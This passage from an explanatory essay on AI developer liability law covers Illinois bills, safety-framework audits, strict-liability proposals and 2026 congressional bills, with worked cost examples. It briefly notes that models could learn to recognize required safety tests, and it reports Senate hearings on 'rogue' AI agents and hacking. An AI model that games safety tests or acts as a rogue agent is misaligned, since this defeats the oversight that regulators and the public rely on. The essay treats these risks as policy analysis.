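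The protocol would not have to promise much. It would have to include "high-level" summaries of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, including "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors. For each threshold, the developer would illustrate what it "may" do. The bill also seems to require the developer to follow the protocol only until release, so the developer might keep the shield even if it broke a promise to monitor users afterward.

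In the example, a developer would be liable only if it had broken a promise, which happens four times as often under the strong framework. The strong framework would cost it $2.4 million and the weak one $600,000. Both figures are lower than under present law, but the gap between them grows from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. The strong framework would have to prevent three-quarters of accidents to be cheaper, compared with a little over a fifth today.

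A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. PPC Land notes that complying with a substantially similar framework in another state would also be enough. A developer that complied with California's SB 53 might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois that California's legislature did not grant.

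Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The bill never left committee. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### Audits and minimum content

Illinois instead passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, and it requires large AI companies to write frameworks and undergo an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The bill had broad support in the legislature (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law firm FMG Law says that the auditors check whether a developer has complied with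 its own framework, and that some industry groups dispute the requirement.

Such audits could strengthen or weaken the incentive to choose a weak framework. Suppose an auditor's report makes a broken promise easier to prove, so that victims win 80 percent of those suits instead of 60 percent. The strong framework would then cost $6.4 million and the weak one $4.6 million, widening the gap to $1.8 million. But developers that expect an audit should also keep more of their promises. If the developer broke the strong framework only 10 percent of the time, its cost would fall to $5.2 million, and the gap would shrink to $600,000. The weak framework is still cheaper in both cases because the auditor checks only whether the developer keeps its promises, not whether they are good enough.

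A statute could set minimum content for safety frameworks, so that no developer could avoid liability by leaving a test out of its own. It might require every large developer to test a new model for hacking ability before its staff use it widely, and to keep the model off the internet until the results are in. A plaintiff would also have a much stronger negligence per se argument, because the legislature would have chosen the precaution. The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal to require child-safety tests for chatbots would work this way.

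However, legislators may choose badly or fall behind. Ball points out that lawmakers wrote thresholds for regulating models before developers began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve models after their initial training. Many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, even though these were plainly among the most capable. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A required test could also become useless once models learn to recognize it, and developers would still have to pay for it.

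The best minimum requirements are probably broad and leave the method open, such as testing for a named danger before internal use and getting an independent review of the results. A regulator could update the details, as New York's new office might do under the RAISE Act. Developers could still compete to promise as little as possible above the minimum, but they would start from a higher level.

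### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making ignorance more expensive for developers. A developer that loses a tort suit would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or at least taken reasonable steps to do so. Another proposal would impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired competent, independent people to investigate the relevant risks periodically. If such a developer caused a catastrophe, its directors and officers could also be personally liable.

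Suppose an accident causes $10 million of harm. A developer that investigated the danger beforehand has a 40 percent chance of losing the suit, because its own reports help the plaintiff, while one that didn't investigate has a 30 percent chance. Not investigating therefore saves a developer $1 million in expected damages. If the law doubled damages for developers that failed to investigate, one that didn't investigate would expect to pay 0.30 × $20 million, or $6 million, compared with $4 million for one that did.

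But the developer owes the extra damages only if the plaintiff wins. If ignorance reduced the developer's chance of losing to below 20 percent, remaining ignorant would still be cheaper than investigating. This is most likely for slow or scattered harms, where a fine that did not depend on a successful lawsuit would work better.

Under Ramakrishnan's last proposal, a developer that tortiously causes a catastrophe would owe penalties or extra damages if it had not used a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer did use and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. Its directors and officers could also be personally liable. This rule is stricter than *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Hand considered whether a radio was cheap and reliable.

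This proposal does more than the others to discourage developers from promising less. A developer that deleted a safeguard from its framework would gain little if a rival still used it. But the proposal might also reward developers for copying a rival's expensive and useless precaution, because leaving it out would be risky. Developers might respond by keeping their precautions secret, so that nobody could accuse them of raising the standard, or by quietly agreeing not to adopt costly ones. A court could reduce the copying of useless precautions by excusing a developer that had examined the precaution and recorded a good reason for rejecting it.

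Ramakrishnan does not expect changes to liability to be enough. A company that already owes more than it can pay may take greater risks in the hope of earning its way out, which would be especially dangerous if the company is racing to build superhuman AI. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and that give independent parties the power to check that they do.

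### Strict liability

Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove breach, so they would not need the framework as evidence of it. In the example, if victims always won, the developer's expected liability would be $20 million under either framework. If the strong framework reduced the chance of harm from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, it would save the developer $2 million. Under present law, the strong framework would still be more expensive than the weak one, even with that reduction.

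Weil is the best-known advocate of this approach for AI. In their comments to California, Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause and lets them find the cheapest way to reduce it. A developer would not have to agree with regulators about how dangerous its model was, because it would pay only if harm occurred. They think the case is strongest for extreme risks and for injuries to people who have no contract with the developer.

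According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also argues that negligence law examines individual precautions but not the decision to undertake a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier. The driver exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury find the choice negligent. Strict liability would make the driver take that extra risk into account. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would be as forgiving toward a developer that released a model it could not make safe, because society does not accept that kind of risk as it accepts the risk of driving.

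The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, turned the idea into a model bill in July 2026. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be strictly liable if a model caused:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injuries to at least 500 people
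- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence. Its bill would let victims sue individually or as a class, and would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its customers. A developer that released its model weights would remain responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. The Illinois bill would have given developers immunity for many of the same disasters.

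The harm can come from one event or build up over any 12 months, so the bill might cover a chatbot that contributed to 100 suicides in a year. It would probably not cover the hospital's $6 million loss, unless a court treated six days of canceled operations as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill preserves existing negligence claims, so for smaller accidents, developers would have the same reasons to promise less as they do now.

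Ramakrishnan's point about punitive damages would apply even to catastrophes. If victims who can show a broken promise had a 25 percent chance of winning another $1 billion in punitive damages, the cost of the strong framework would rise to $21 million and that of the weak one to $20.25 million. The 25 percent figure is probably too high, since a broken promise alone rarely shows conscious disregard of a danger. Even so, the strong framework would be cheaper if it prevented more than about 4 percent of accidents. On these numbers, strict liability leaves some incentive to promise less, but a much weaker one than negligence does.

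Ramakrishnan's other objections are more serious. A developer under strict liability would pay for the harm its model caused but would not receive all the benefits, so it might withhold a model that helped criminals attack some networks even if it helped many more people defend theirs. Strict liability could also encourage developers to release weights openly, because victims would often be unable to show which model an attacker had used. Under negligence, a jury could at least blame the developer for choosing the more dangerous kind of release.

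The public might also learn less about what developers do, because plaintiffs who do not need to prove carelessness have less reason to seek a company's test results and internal messages. The prospect of punitive damages would still give them some reason to do so.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2026 the Senate began to consider liability more seriously, largely because of the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor reported that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill but had not released its text. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A published framework would be an obvious thing to show the secretary. Whether an injured person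 could also sue for breach of the duty would depend on the final wording.

On September 30, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents and developers' liability (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Its chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, said that AI developers should face product-liability standards (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Hawley's support for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

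By the next day, Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties could make developers take containment more seriously, but they could also make them even more reluctant to write down what they know. If prosecutors had to prove knowledge or recklessness, an internal warning that managers ignored would be strong evidence.

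Hawley had already proposed the AI LEAD Act with Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle the dispute over whether software is a product and help families suing chatbot companies.

In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic risks.

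None of these proposals appeared to have become law by early December 2026. IAPP, a privacy association, warned in September that the chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election might be remote. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.
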